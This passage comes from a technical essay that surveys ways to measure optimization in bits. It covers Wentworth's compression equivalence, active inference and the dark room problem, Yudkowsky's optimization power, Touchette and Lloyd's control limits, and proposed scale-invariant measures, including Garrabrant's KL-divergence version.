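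Wentworth answered that these examples describe only part of the world. Energy matters because it is limited and has many uses. Whoever lifts the rocks to the top row can no longer use that energy to save bits in the description of something else. In localdeity's final example, turning one huge stone die takes as much energy as turning a thousand small ones. Choosing the top face of the huge die counts as 2.6 bits of compression, while choosing the top faces of all the small dice counts as 2,585. Both use the same energy and so give up the same number of bits elsewhere, which means the lost energy cannot explain the difference. The examples show that compression is a poor measure of effort, but this doesn't affect its equivalence with expected utility.

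### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Adele Lopez thought the result gave an intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, a way of reinterpreting beliefs as utilities and utilities as beliefs. The rotation, which belongs to Jeffrey's theory of desirability, treats each event as a point whose coordinates are its probability and its probability multiplied by its desirability. The event's desirability is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. Rotating all the points by the same small angle changes the slopes but keeps them in order, so an agent with the new probabilities and desirabilities has the same preferences between events.

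Alex Mennen replied that he saw no connection, because the second coordinate depends on the agent's beliefs and Wentworth's conversion does not use them. The switch example supports him. With utilities of 1 and 0, M₂ gives A a probability of 2/3 whether the agent believes A has a 10% or a 90% chance, but the second coordinate of A is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

### Active inference

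Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said all this. In a comment under the post, MacDermott confirmed that the idea is part of active inference, a theory that Friston developed. According to the theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will observe, and it reduces its prediction errors both by revising its beliefs and by acting on the world. Its goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, here P*, which gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. The agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy. Written in bits, this is

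G(π) = −E[log₂ P*(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))],

where o is a future observation, s is the state of the world, and Q stands for the agent's predictions if it follows π. The first term is Wentworth's expected code length, with P* in place of M₂. MacDermott notes that Friston often obtains P* by applying a softmax to a utility function. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the observation will change the agent's beliefs about the state on average. (MacDermott's version adds the information gain, which would make the agent avoid learning anything.)

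The information gain makes the scale of the utilities affect what the agent does. If the agent will see the position of the switch clearly, the information it expects to gain is the entropy of the position, and subtracting that from the expected code length leaves only the KL divergence. With utilities of 1 and 0, G is 0.085 bits if the agent leaves the switch alone and 0.216 bits if it acts, so it leaves the switch alone and gets A half the time. With utilities of 10 and 0, the figures are 4.001 and 0.532 bits, so it acts. The scale sets the rate at which the agent trades utility against information. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa et al., 2020) describes the inverse temperature as how motivated the agent is to reach the states with the highest reward, and proves that the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximizes expected reward in the limit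 where the inverse temperature goes to infinity.

In practice the designer sets the rate. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) uses the word "utility" for the part of the formula that contains the preferences. *JAXbounce* (2026) presents an agent for a game similar to Pong, with a bell-shaped preference distribution centered on the signal for hitting the ball. The designer chooses both the width of the curve and the factor, 5, that multiplies each plan's score. This agent ignores information gain.

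Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much such choices matter. Their agents had to learn to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. Some had a "hard" goal, which put nearly all the probability on one tile, and others had a "soft" goal, which put more probability on tiles closer to the target. Some had a separate target for each step, and others had only the final one. All ten agents with hard goals for each step succeeded from the eighth of 200 episodes onwards. Among agents with only a final goal, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, after which at least 60% of them reached the goal in most episodes.

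The drop has to do with the KL divergence in the formula. An agent that knows a route to the goal also knows that it will be on some other tile until the last move, and each of those steps counts heavily against the route. When it has rarely tried a route, it spreads its prediction over many tiles. The divergence is the expected code length minus the entropy of the prediction, so the agent's uncertainty lowers the divergence for an unfamiliar route by up to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, at each step. As a result, the agents rated some failing routes above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, as programmers do in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. In both cases, the designer has to supply the unit of value.

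### The dark room

Friston's wider theory, the free-energy principle, is that organisms act to keep their average surprise low. Critics have asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this question as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

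Friston, the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of sensory signals, H(s), from the average surprise of an organism with a particular model of the world, H(s|m). A dark room guarantees only that H(s) is low. An animal whose model predicts food, light and company will find the room very surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling species have a different model and stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) concludes that the problem is just a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

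Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the principle is true by definition if the model can be anything. He imagines four robots that film football matches and try to reduce their surprise, each assigning probabilities in its own way. All four see a patch of pink in the corner of the picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another considers a picture made of blobs normal and does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston concedes that minimizing surprise is a truism by itself, but he argues that in any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy and natural selection will favour it. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that there is one best model for each environment, since many different animals live in the same wood.

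Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the problem. They argued that even if curiosity is useful in the long run, people also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and not all of these motives can be reduced to useful exploration. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimizes expected free energy will leave a dark room to gain information, even if this means more surprise in the short term. They admitted that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they called the free-energy principle a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. Their argument also stops applying once the agent has nothing left to learn outside, because then only its preferences can keep it out of the room.

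Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, appeal to preferences directly. They treat goals as predictions that the organism holds with high precision, some innate and others acquired through habit or from parents and peers. A hungry animal predicts that it will be full and eats to make the prediction come true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which is sympathetic to the free-energy principle, objects to calling this optimism, since an agent that seeks dark rooms would be fulfilling its predictions too. Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, thinks the principle can avoid the problem only by becoming a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world.

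These critics want a theory that explains where motives come from. P* can give rollercoasters a high probability, but that only records that somebody likes them, not why. A utility function doesn't explain why either, so the complaint counts against active inference as a theory of the mind and much less against P* as a way to write down preferences.

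## Counting how good an outcome is against chance

Wentworth defended his approach by pointing to how many states of the world an agent would accept, though his formula doesn't count those states. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an older measure that does count them in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It uses the agent's preferences to rank the possible outcomes, then takes the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

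### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure, optimization power, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, a share of 1/4, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target.

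Plain counting depends on how somebody lists the outcomes. One commenter pointed out that a list could include a zillion ways for the laws of physics to break, and then anything that left the laws of physics alone would seem to have hit a tiny target. The remedy is to weight the outcomes by a baseline distribution:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability at baseline. A score of 2 bits now means that the world would have done this well one time in four anyway. The score of an action is the average of OP(x) over the outcomes that the action may lead to.

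In the switch example, position A scores 1 bit, because the baseline reaches it half the time. Position B scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as B. The agent gets A 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9 bits. Doing nothing averages 0.5 bits, because half the cases score 1 bit and the other half score 0, the lowest possible score. With eight equally likely outcomes, doing nothing averages 1.088 bits, and as the ranking gets finer, the average approaches 1.443 bits, or one nat. An average score is therefore hard to interpret without subtracting the average for doing nothing.

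For the switch, the difference is 0.4 bits. Wentworth's code also gave 0.4 bits when the utilities were 1 and 0, but 4 bits when they were 10 and 0. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.4 bits in both cases.

### An ordering without a scale

Optimization power depends only on the order of the outcomes, so changing the utilities without changing that order does not affect the score. The measure also applies to processes that have no obvious utility function.

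Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, thinks this is how it should be. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering, while an agent also has to choose between uncertain results. For example, with five states ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one action might give a 30% chance of state 2 and a 70% chance of state 4, while another gives a 40% chance of state 1 and a 60% chance of state 5. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better, so an agent also needs numbers for how much better one state is than another. Natural selection doesn't involve this kind of choice, since mutations arise at random and some die out. Neither does gradient descent, which trains neural networks in small steps that reduce their error.

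Others in the discussion were less sure that the line falls there. One suggested that a ball rolling downhill might have something like utilities if it ended up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. He admitted that measuring the ball's optimization against utilities taken from its own behaviour would be circular. Ortega and Braun's reward has the same problem. Altair replied that he had never needed such weights and works with deterministic systems, where nothing happens "more often" than anything else.

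An ordering can show that a system is moving up, but not how strongly it is optimizing. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, defends a definition based on orderings but acknowledges that comparing the strength of two trajectories typically requires a probability measure or even a utility function. Yudkowsky's measure uses a probability measure, so its bits come from the baseline and don't depend on how strong anyone's preferences are.

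The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Suppose an agent achieves the second best of three equally likely outcomes. It scores 0.585 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The problem is more serious when scores are averaged over uncertain outcomes, because averaging treats them as utilities, which may differ from the agent's own. If Altair's five states are equally likely at baseline, the first action averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. But an agent with utilities of 0, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the five states prefers the first action, which has an expected utility of 7.4, compared with 5.4 for the second.

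Yudkowsky wrote that to judge a mind by uncertain outcomes, an observer must know or infer its utility function, and can then count how many of its possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the plan it chose. The observer also needs probabilities for each plan's possible outcomes. If the mind has more accurate probabilities than the observer, the count will underestimate it. Yudkowsky's warning sign for this is that the mind's plans keep doing better on average than the observer expected.

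### Who supplies the baseline

Someone builds a robot that tidies a room. The builder gives the room a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. This example also comes from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If a housemate would have tidied the room on half of all days, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work.

*Selection vs Control* (2019), by Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, describes cases where the baseline is fairly objective. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, has an explicit set of candidates, so one can compare its choice with a candidate drawn at random. A controller acts on the world directly and takes only one path, so comparing that path with others requires deciding what else could have happened. Demski finds the unoptimized baseline much less clear in this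 case.

Demski (2023) sharpens the problem in *Meaning & Agency* with an example from Yudkowsky. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns. To measure the friend's optimization power, you could compare the journey with one in which the driver turns at random at every junction. But your actual beliefs don't give you that baseline, because you believe the friend is trying to reach the airport and so expect to arrive whichever way they turn. To build the baseline, you have to disregard the friend's purpose while keeping the roads and the car as they are, and that requires knowing which part of the world is the agent.

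If Demski is right, optimization power can measure an agent only after somebody has located it, so searching an unfamiliar system for high scores won't find agents. This limitation matters much less for the robot, because its builder can leave it out of the room.

### Two buttons

A commenter gave the example of two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If one counts all possible states of the world, pressing the first button scores vastly more. The commenter objected that the measure is based only on the state an agent reaches, not on how the agent got there. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score may depend more on the surroundings than on the agent.

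A different baseline removes most of the gap. If the agent would otherwise have pressed one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a baseline probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0. The vast score comes from a baseline with no buttons, which credits the agent with the work of whoever installed them. The commenter saw that a baseline could be adapted to the situation, but thought finding the correct one was the entire problem.

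However, the score doesn't measure effort, whichever baseline is used. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder.

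Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because the reader's mind finds the short program without noticeable effort. He considers human impressiveness a more complicated notion that must be built from optimization power and facts about how humans search. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. A commenter on *Optimization* remarked that without some such correction, the "best" algorithm is usually to try every possibility.

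### The world or the observer's ignorance

Probabilities usually describe what somebody knows. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid optimizes when astronomers can predict its path years in advance. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, but the success of Tesla and SpaceX would not have surprised a good enough predictor. Garrett Baker objected similarly under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that the better you understand how an agent works, the less its results surprise you, so nothing would be an optimizer to somebody who knew everything.

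Altair replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer. Learning how the robot works makes a tidy room less surprising, but it doesn't change the probability of a tidy room without the robot. The more certain the builder becomes that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the higher the robot scores.

This answers Baker's objection as he stated it, but the score still depends on what the observer knows. If the world is deterministic, somebody who knew everything would know what the room would look like without the robot. If it would be untidy, a tidy room has a baseline probability of zero and the robot's score is infinite. If it would be tidy, the robot scores zero. Any score in between requires either real randomness or some ignorance about what would have happened.

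A participant in the discussion proposed replacing imagined worlds with a controlled experiment, in which someone sets up the messy room, records what happens with the robot in it, then sets up the room again without the robot. Over many trials, this would give a frequency for the baseline. But that frequency, and therefore the number of bits, is a fact about the world only once someone has fixed which conditions may vary between trials. If every trial starts from exactly the same state, a deterministic room always ends up the same way, and the score is again zero or infinite.

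Yudkowsky considered the link to an observer's beliefs an advantage, because he wanted highly optimized outcomes to count as evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this inference makes a common statistical mistake. Suppose any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least this good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A high score is evidence of an optimizer only if an optimizer would have been more likely than chance to produce that outcome.

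The observer also has to know what the agent wants. Any string of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for a mind that wanted exactly that string, and it scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's test is whether describing a mind's goals and power shortens the whole description of what happens. It doesn't here, because naming the desired string takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. If the same string came up in the next 30 tosses, supposing such a mind would start to shorten the description.

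### What one bit of observation can buy

An agent usually needs to know something about its surroundings to do well, and we can also measure that knowledge in bits. Wentworth asked whether each bit an agent observes allows it at most one extra bit of optimization.

To make the question precise, he gave the agent a random goal, a long string of bits that were each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent sees the goal, observes something about its environment and then acts. The number of bits of optimization is the greatest possible mutual information between the goal and the outcome, where mutual information is how much somebody could learn about the goal by looking at the outcome.

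The conjecture holds in Wentworth's simplest example. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a switch works normally or in reverse. An agent that can't see the coin gets each position half the time whatever it does, so it has 0 bits of optimization. If it sees the coin, it can choose the position, so observing one bit gives it one bit of optimization.

It fails for a certain kind of lock. The agent enters a number with 1,000 binary digits, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the lock accepts even numbers or odd ones. The lock prints the number if it accepts it and zero if it doesn't. An agent that sees the coin sets the last digit to satisfy the lock and chooses the other 999 freely, which gives it 999 bits of optimization. An agent that doesn't see the coin has half its entries rejected and gets only about 500 bits. Observing one bit therefore adds about 499 bits of optimization,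 and the gain would be larger if the lock took longer numbers.

Wentworth accepted a more extreme counterexample, in which a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. The agent gets about a billionth of a bit through on average without the password, and the full million with it.

Yudkowsky's measure gives almost the same result for the lock. Suppose the agent wants the lock to print a number with a particular first 999 digits and considers everything else equally bad. If the baseline is a number entered at random, the chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so success scores 1,000 bits and failure scores 0. The agent that sees the coin averages 1,000 bits, and the one that doesn't averages 500.

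Observing one fair coin can at most double an agent's best average score. An agent that can't see the coin can guess how it fell and then do what a sighted agent would do. Since optimization power is never negative, the better of the two guesses gives an average score at least half that of the sighted agent. This limits the gain only as a proportion, so the observation can still add many bits when the score is large.

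### The limit on feedback control

There is a theorem that seems to contradict this. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, both then at MIT, studied controllers that try to reduce the entropy of a physical system. A blind controller acts without observing the system, while a sighted one can fit its actions to what it sees. (Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

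H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C),

where X is the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards, and C is the action. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller can achieve. Each bit of information about the system can thus add at most one bit to the reduction.

Their example applies to the switch. Suppose the controller can only leave the switch alone or flip it. If A and B start out equally likely, they stay equally likely after any blind action, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that sees the position can flip B to A and remove the whole bit of entropy. An agent that gets A 90% of the time reduces the entropy by 0.531 bits, so it must have at least 0.531 bits of information about where the switch stood. An observation that is right 90% of the time supplies exactly this much.

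If the controller can instead force the switch to A from either position, it can remove the full bit without first checking the switch's position. Yudkowsky describes such a case, in which a switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. By the second law of thermodynamics, forcing the switch moves the bit of entropy somewhere else that nobody cares about, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat.

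The proof takes only a few steps, which *Proof Explained* sets out. Consider only the occasions when a sighted controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions, it does just what a blind controller would do if it always chose c, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Adding I(X; C), which is H(X) − H(X|C), to both sides turns the first term into H(X). The final entropy H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), so replacing H(X′|C) with H(X′) cannot increase the left side, and this gives the theorem.

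One can also use the theorem to infer how much a controller must know. In a game from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player enters another. The output is 00000 if the strings match and the computer's string otherwise. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A player who sees none of the digits can reduce it by at most 1 bit, so the first player must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, and actually has 4. Testing the same player only on strings that end in 1 raises the minimum from 1.17 to 3 bits.

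### Why the lock does not break the limit

In the theorem, ΔH_blind is the best blind result from any starting distribution, not just the one the sighted controller faces. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, points out that ΔH_blind can't be calculated from the actual starting distribution alone. This is because the starting states on occasions when the controller takes a given action c may be distributed quite differently from the starting states overall.

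A harsher version of the string game shows how much this matters. Matching strings still produce 00000, but differing strings produce one of the other 31 strings at random. If the computer's string is equally likely to be either of two, the starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who knows which one it is has 1 bit of information and can reduce the entropy to zero. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two, which gives an output entropy of 3.48 bits, so the 1 bit of information makes the final entropy 3.48 bits lower than blind play does. The theorem still holds. When the computer's string is known from the start, a blind player can always match it and keep the entropy at zero, so ΔH_blind is zero. The theorem therefore allows a player with 1 bit of information to remove at most 1 bit of entropy, which is the amount the informed player removes.

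The lock doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because Wentworth and Touchette and Lloyd measure different things. Wentworth measures how much the outcome varies with the goal. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much the entropy of a system falls under one fixed way of controlling it. If the goal in the lock example is fixed, the coin is the only source of uncertainty at the start, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent doesn't see the coin, the lock prints either the number the agent entered or zero, each half the time. If the agent does see it, the lock prints one of two numbers that differ only in the last digit, also with equal probability. The output has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. Seeing the coin changes which outcomes occur but not how uncertain they are, so there is no extra reduction in entropy for the theorem to limit.

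Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't carry over directly to expected utility. Any controller's gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. If the blind controller may start from any state, it can take the best pair and do at least as well. Every controller would then have the same upper limit, whatever it had observed. *Proof Explained* lists an expected-utility version of the theorem as a question for further research.

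A related theorem, in *Do-Divergence*, compares a sighted agent with a blind one in the same environment. The blind agent takes each action as often as the sighted one, but independently of the observation. The KL divergence of the sighted agent's outcomes from the blind agent's is at most the mutual information between action and observation. In the lock example, both quantities are 1 bit, because seeing the coin doubles the probability of each of the two numbers the agent wants. The same doubling adds 500 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, which gives 1,000 bits for every success, because the agent now succeeds every time instead of half the time.

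## Measures that do not depend on the scale of utility

Optimization power gives the same number of bits regardless of the scale of an agent's utilities, but only because it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Wentworth's code takes those differences into account, but multiplying the utilities also multiplies its number of bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that uses the strength of an agent's preferences without depending on the unit of utility. They began looking for one in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* in May 2023. In a follow-up that August, they asked which conditions such a measure should meet.

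### Dividing out the unit

The obvious way to remove a unit is to divide one amount of utility by another. Altair tried this in 2012, in *mathematical measures of optimization power*. He wanted power to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant power to make expected utility grow exponentially, since an optimizer can improve itself and get better and better returns. This led him to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. For a single step from a baseline distribution p to the distribution q that results from the agent's action, the formula becomes

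(E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|.

The agent in the switch example scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and it still scores 0.8 if its utilities are 10 and 0. But utilities of 2 and 1, which represent the same preferences, give 0.4/1.5 = 0.27, and utilities of 0.5 and −0.5 make the formula divide by zero. Altair saw that his formula needs a natural zero for utility. He suggested setting it at the state of having no resources, in which an optimizer can't do anything. *What is optimization power, formally?* calls his attempt promising but inconclusive.

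Alex Mennen, commenting on Altair's post, proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. If the options are to set the switch to A or B, the agent scores 0.8 on every scale. This removes the unit and the need for a zero point, but the result is in standard deviations, not bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the logarithm. Yudkowsky had asked how much of the baseline's probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They asked how much of its expected utility does, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome:

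−log₂ [ Σ′ p(y)·(u(y) − u_min) / Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u_min) ],

where Σ′ runs only over the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling and shifting cancel out. They rejected the formula because u_min can belong to an outcome that never happens, and they wrote that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily low.

Adding an impossible outcome with very low utility raises A's score. With the ordinary switch, all of the baseline's utility above the worst outcome comes from A, so A scores 0 bits, the same as B. If the switch also has an impossible third position with a utility of −1,000, A scores 0.999 bits, and lower utilities bring the score closer to Yudkowsky's 1 bit. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

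### Six requirements

For a finite number of possible outcomes, the follow-up states six formal requirements for a measure OP(p, q, u), where p is the baseline, q is the distribution if the agent acts, and u is the agent's utility function.

- Continuity: a small enough change in p, q or u changes the score only slightly.
- Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
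- Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q[u] = E_p[u].
- Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q[u] > E_r[u].
- Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λ·OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)·OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

Convex-linearity means that tossing a coin to choose between two actions gets the average of their scores. A measure with this property can be written as the average of the scores of individual outcomes, just as entropy is the average of their information content.

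Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but fails the other three. In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample, three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at baseline. One option guarantees the middle outcome, so it has an expected utility of 3 and, as the second best of three, scores 0.585 bits. Another option gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores 0.792 bits, the average of 0 and 1.585.

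The measure does even worse when the options are compared with doing nothing, which has an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.723 bits. The first option has a higher expected utility than doing nothing but a lower average score, while the second has a lower expected utility but a higher average score.

Continuity fails in the same example. If the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome scores 1.585 bits until the two are equal, then drops to 0.585 bits.

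### Why only expected utility is left

Any distribution q is a mixture of certain outcomes. By convex-linearity, the score of q is therefore an average, weighted by q, of numbers f(x), where f(x) is the score for getting x for certain. By strict monotonicity, averages of f rank distributions in the same order as averages of u. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this is possible only if f is a positive affine transformation of u, so f = a·u + b with a > 0. The baseline must score zero, which makes b equal to −a·E_p[u]. The result is

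OP(p, q, u) = a · (E_q[u] − E_p[u]).

The factor a can depend on p and u, but not on q. Invariance under scaling requires a to shrink to a tenth if the utilities grow tenfold, and invariance under translation requires a to stay the same if a constant is added to the utilities. Conversely, any continuous choice of a with these properties meets all six requirements. This is MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1. For example, a can be 1 divided by the difference in utility between the best and the worst outcome, which gives the switch agent a score of 0.4 on any scale.

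The proposition needs an unstated exception. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes must score zero. Because the score is invariant under scaling, shrinking the utilities of an agent with a nonzero score doesn't change its score, which would have to jump to zero when the utilities reach zero. Continuity can therefore hold only if constant utility functions are excluded.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and a rescaled expected utility doesn't do that. They called Proposition 1 moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven, though it doesn't rule one out, because *a* could depend on the baseline and the utilities in some subtle, useful way. They also suspected that Shannon's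 derivation of information from probability might be a misleading model. Shannon had to derive information because probability doesn't measure it directly, but a utility function may already measure optimization.

### Doubts about the requirements

A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose somebody wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under strict monotonicity, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit, and that a person who gains little from a difficult feat hasn't done anything impressive.

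Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. Suppose three outcomes with utilities of 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely, and an agent makes the middle one happen every time. Its expected utility is still 2, so its score must be zero. By its own preferences, the agent has gained nothing, but it has removed all 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The fourth requirement therefore suits a measure of how much an agent benefits, but not a measure of how much it controls events.

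The six requirements also leave out sequences of acts, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledged and considered the most interesting direction for further work. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and Ortega and Braun derived their logarithm from a similar requirement. Without such a requirement for sequences of acts, the six requirements do not lead to a logarithm.

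They suggested that the score for going from p₁ to p₃ should equal the sum of the scores for going from p₁ to p₂ and from p₂ to p₃. If this condition is added to the other six, the factor a must be the same for every baseline, which leaves even less room for an interesting measure.

Requiring scores from separate problems to add up causes a worse conflict, because no such measure can be both strictly monotonic and independent of scale, even without convex-linearity. Suppose an agent has two independent switches and cares ten times as much about the second. If the measure is independent of scale, raising the chance of A from 50% to 90% must score the same for either switch considered alone. The agent's total score is then the same whichever switch it improves. But improving the second switch raises its expected utility ten times as much, so strict monotonicity requires a higher total.

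*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) is a new attempt to do for value what Shannon did for information. It defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. Value is still relative to a goal, but the resource, unlike preferences, has its own unit.

### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe it in the follow-up. It starts from a notion of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the disturbance, this is

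OP(p, q, u) = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

If the action lowers expected utility, the score is instead negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring the world back to a state as good as the baseline. The formula uses utilities only to decide which distributions are at least as good as others, so the unit and zero point of the utility scale don't matter.

The formula corrects Yudkowsky's ranking of the outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The certain middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The distribution closest to the baseline with the same expected utility has probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the score is 0.138 bits. The gamble between the worst and the best outcome is worse than the baseline and scores −0.020 bits. Making one outcome certain is a large disturbance, but it scores low here because a much smaller disturbance would have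 been as good.

The measure is not convex-linear, so it is not an average of scores for single outcomes. The switch agent scores 0.737 bits if it gets A 90% of the time. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to act, it gets A 70% of the time and scores 0.126 bits, far less than half as much. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare the measure to a notion of entropy without a notion of information.

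### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so one could also minimize D(p′‖p). The follow-up doesn't compare the two directions or calculate either for a case like the switch. The figures below come from applying both formulas to the switch example. The last row is for two independent switches, with utility equal to the number at A.

| Result | Least D(p‖p′), in bits | Least D(p′‖p), in bits |
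|---|---|---|
| A 70% of the time | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| A 90% of the time | 0.737 | 0.531 |
| A every time | infinite | 1 |
| Two switches, each at A 90% of the time | 1.246 | 1.062 |

D(p‖p′) uses a code fitted to p′, so the string for B grows without limit as B becomes rarer under p′, while the baseline still produces B half the time. D(p′‖p) uses a code fitted to the baseline, so the string for B is one bit long however rarely the agent lets B happen.

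The difference is largest when failure is already rare. Suppose the baseline gives A in all but one case in a million, and the agent removes the last failures. Garrabrant's version gives an infinite score, while the reversed version gives about 1.4 millionths of a bit. If the baseline already gave A every time, both would be zero, so Garrabrant's version jumps from infinity to zero there. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that it is continuous, which is not true in this case.)

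The reversed version also agrees with Yudkowsky's measure when the agent is certain to get the best outcome, since both then equal minus the logarithm of that outcome's baseline probability. Under the reversed version, two identical switches score exactly twice as much as one, whereas Garrabrant's version gives them 1.246 bits instead of 1.474. If the agent cared more about one switch than the other, neither version could be fully additive. The reversed version works better for measuring how rare a success is, though Garrabrant's might suit a setting where the last failures are the hardest to remove.

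### Goal-directedness as predictability

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems choose by something like a softmax, which would make the absolute scale of their utilities meaningful. In reply, the commenter was asked where that scale would come from. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) estimates it from a system's behaviour. The paper follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a hypothesis about a system's goal improves predictions of its actions.

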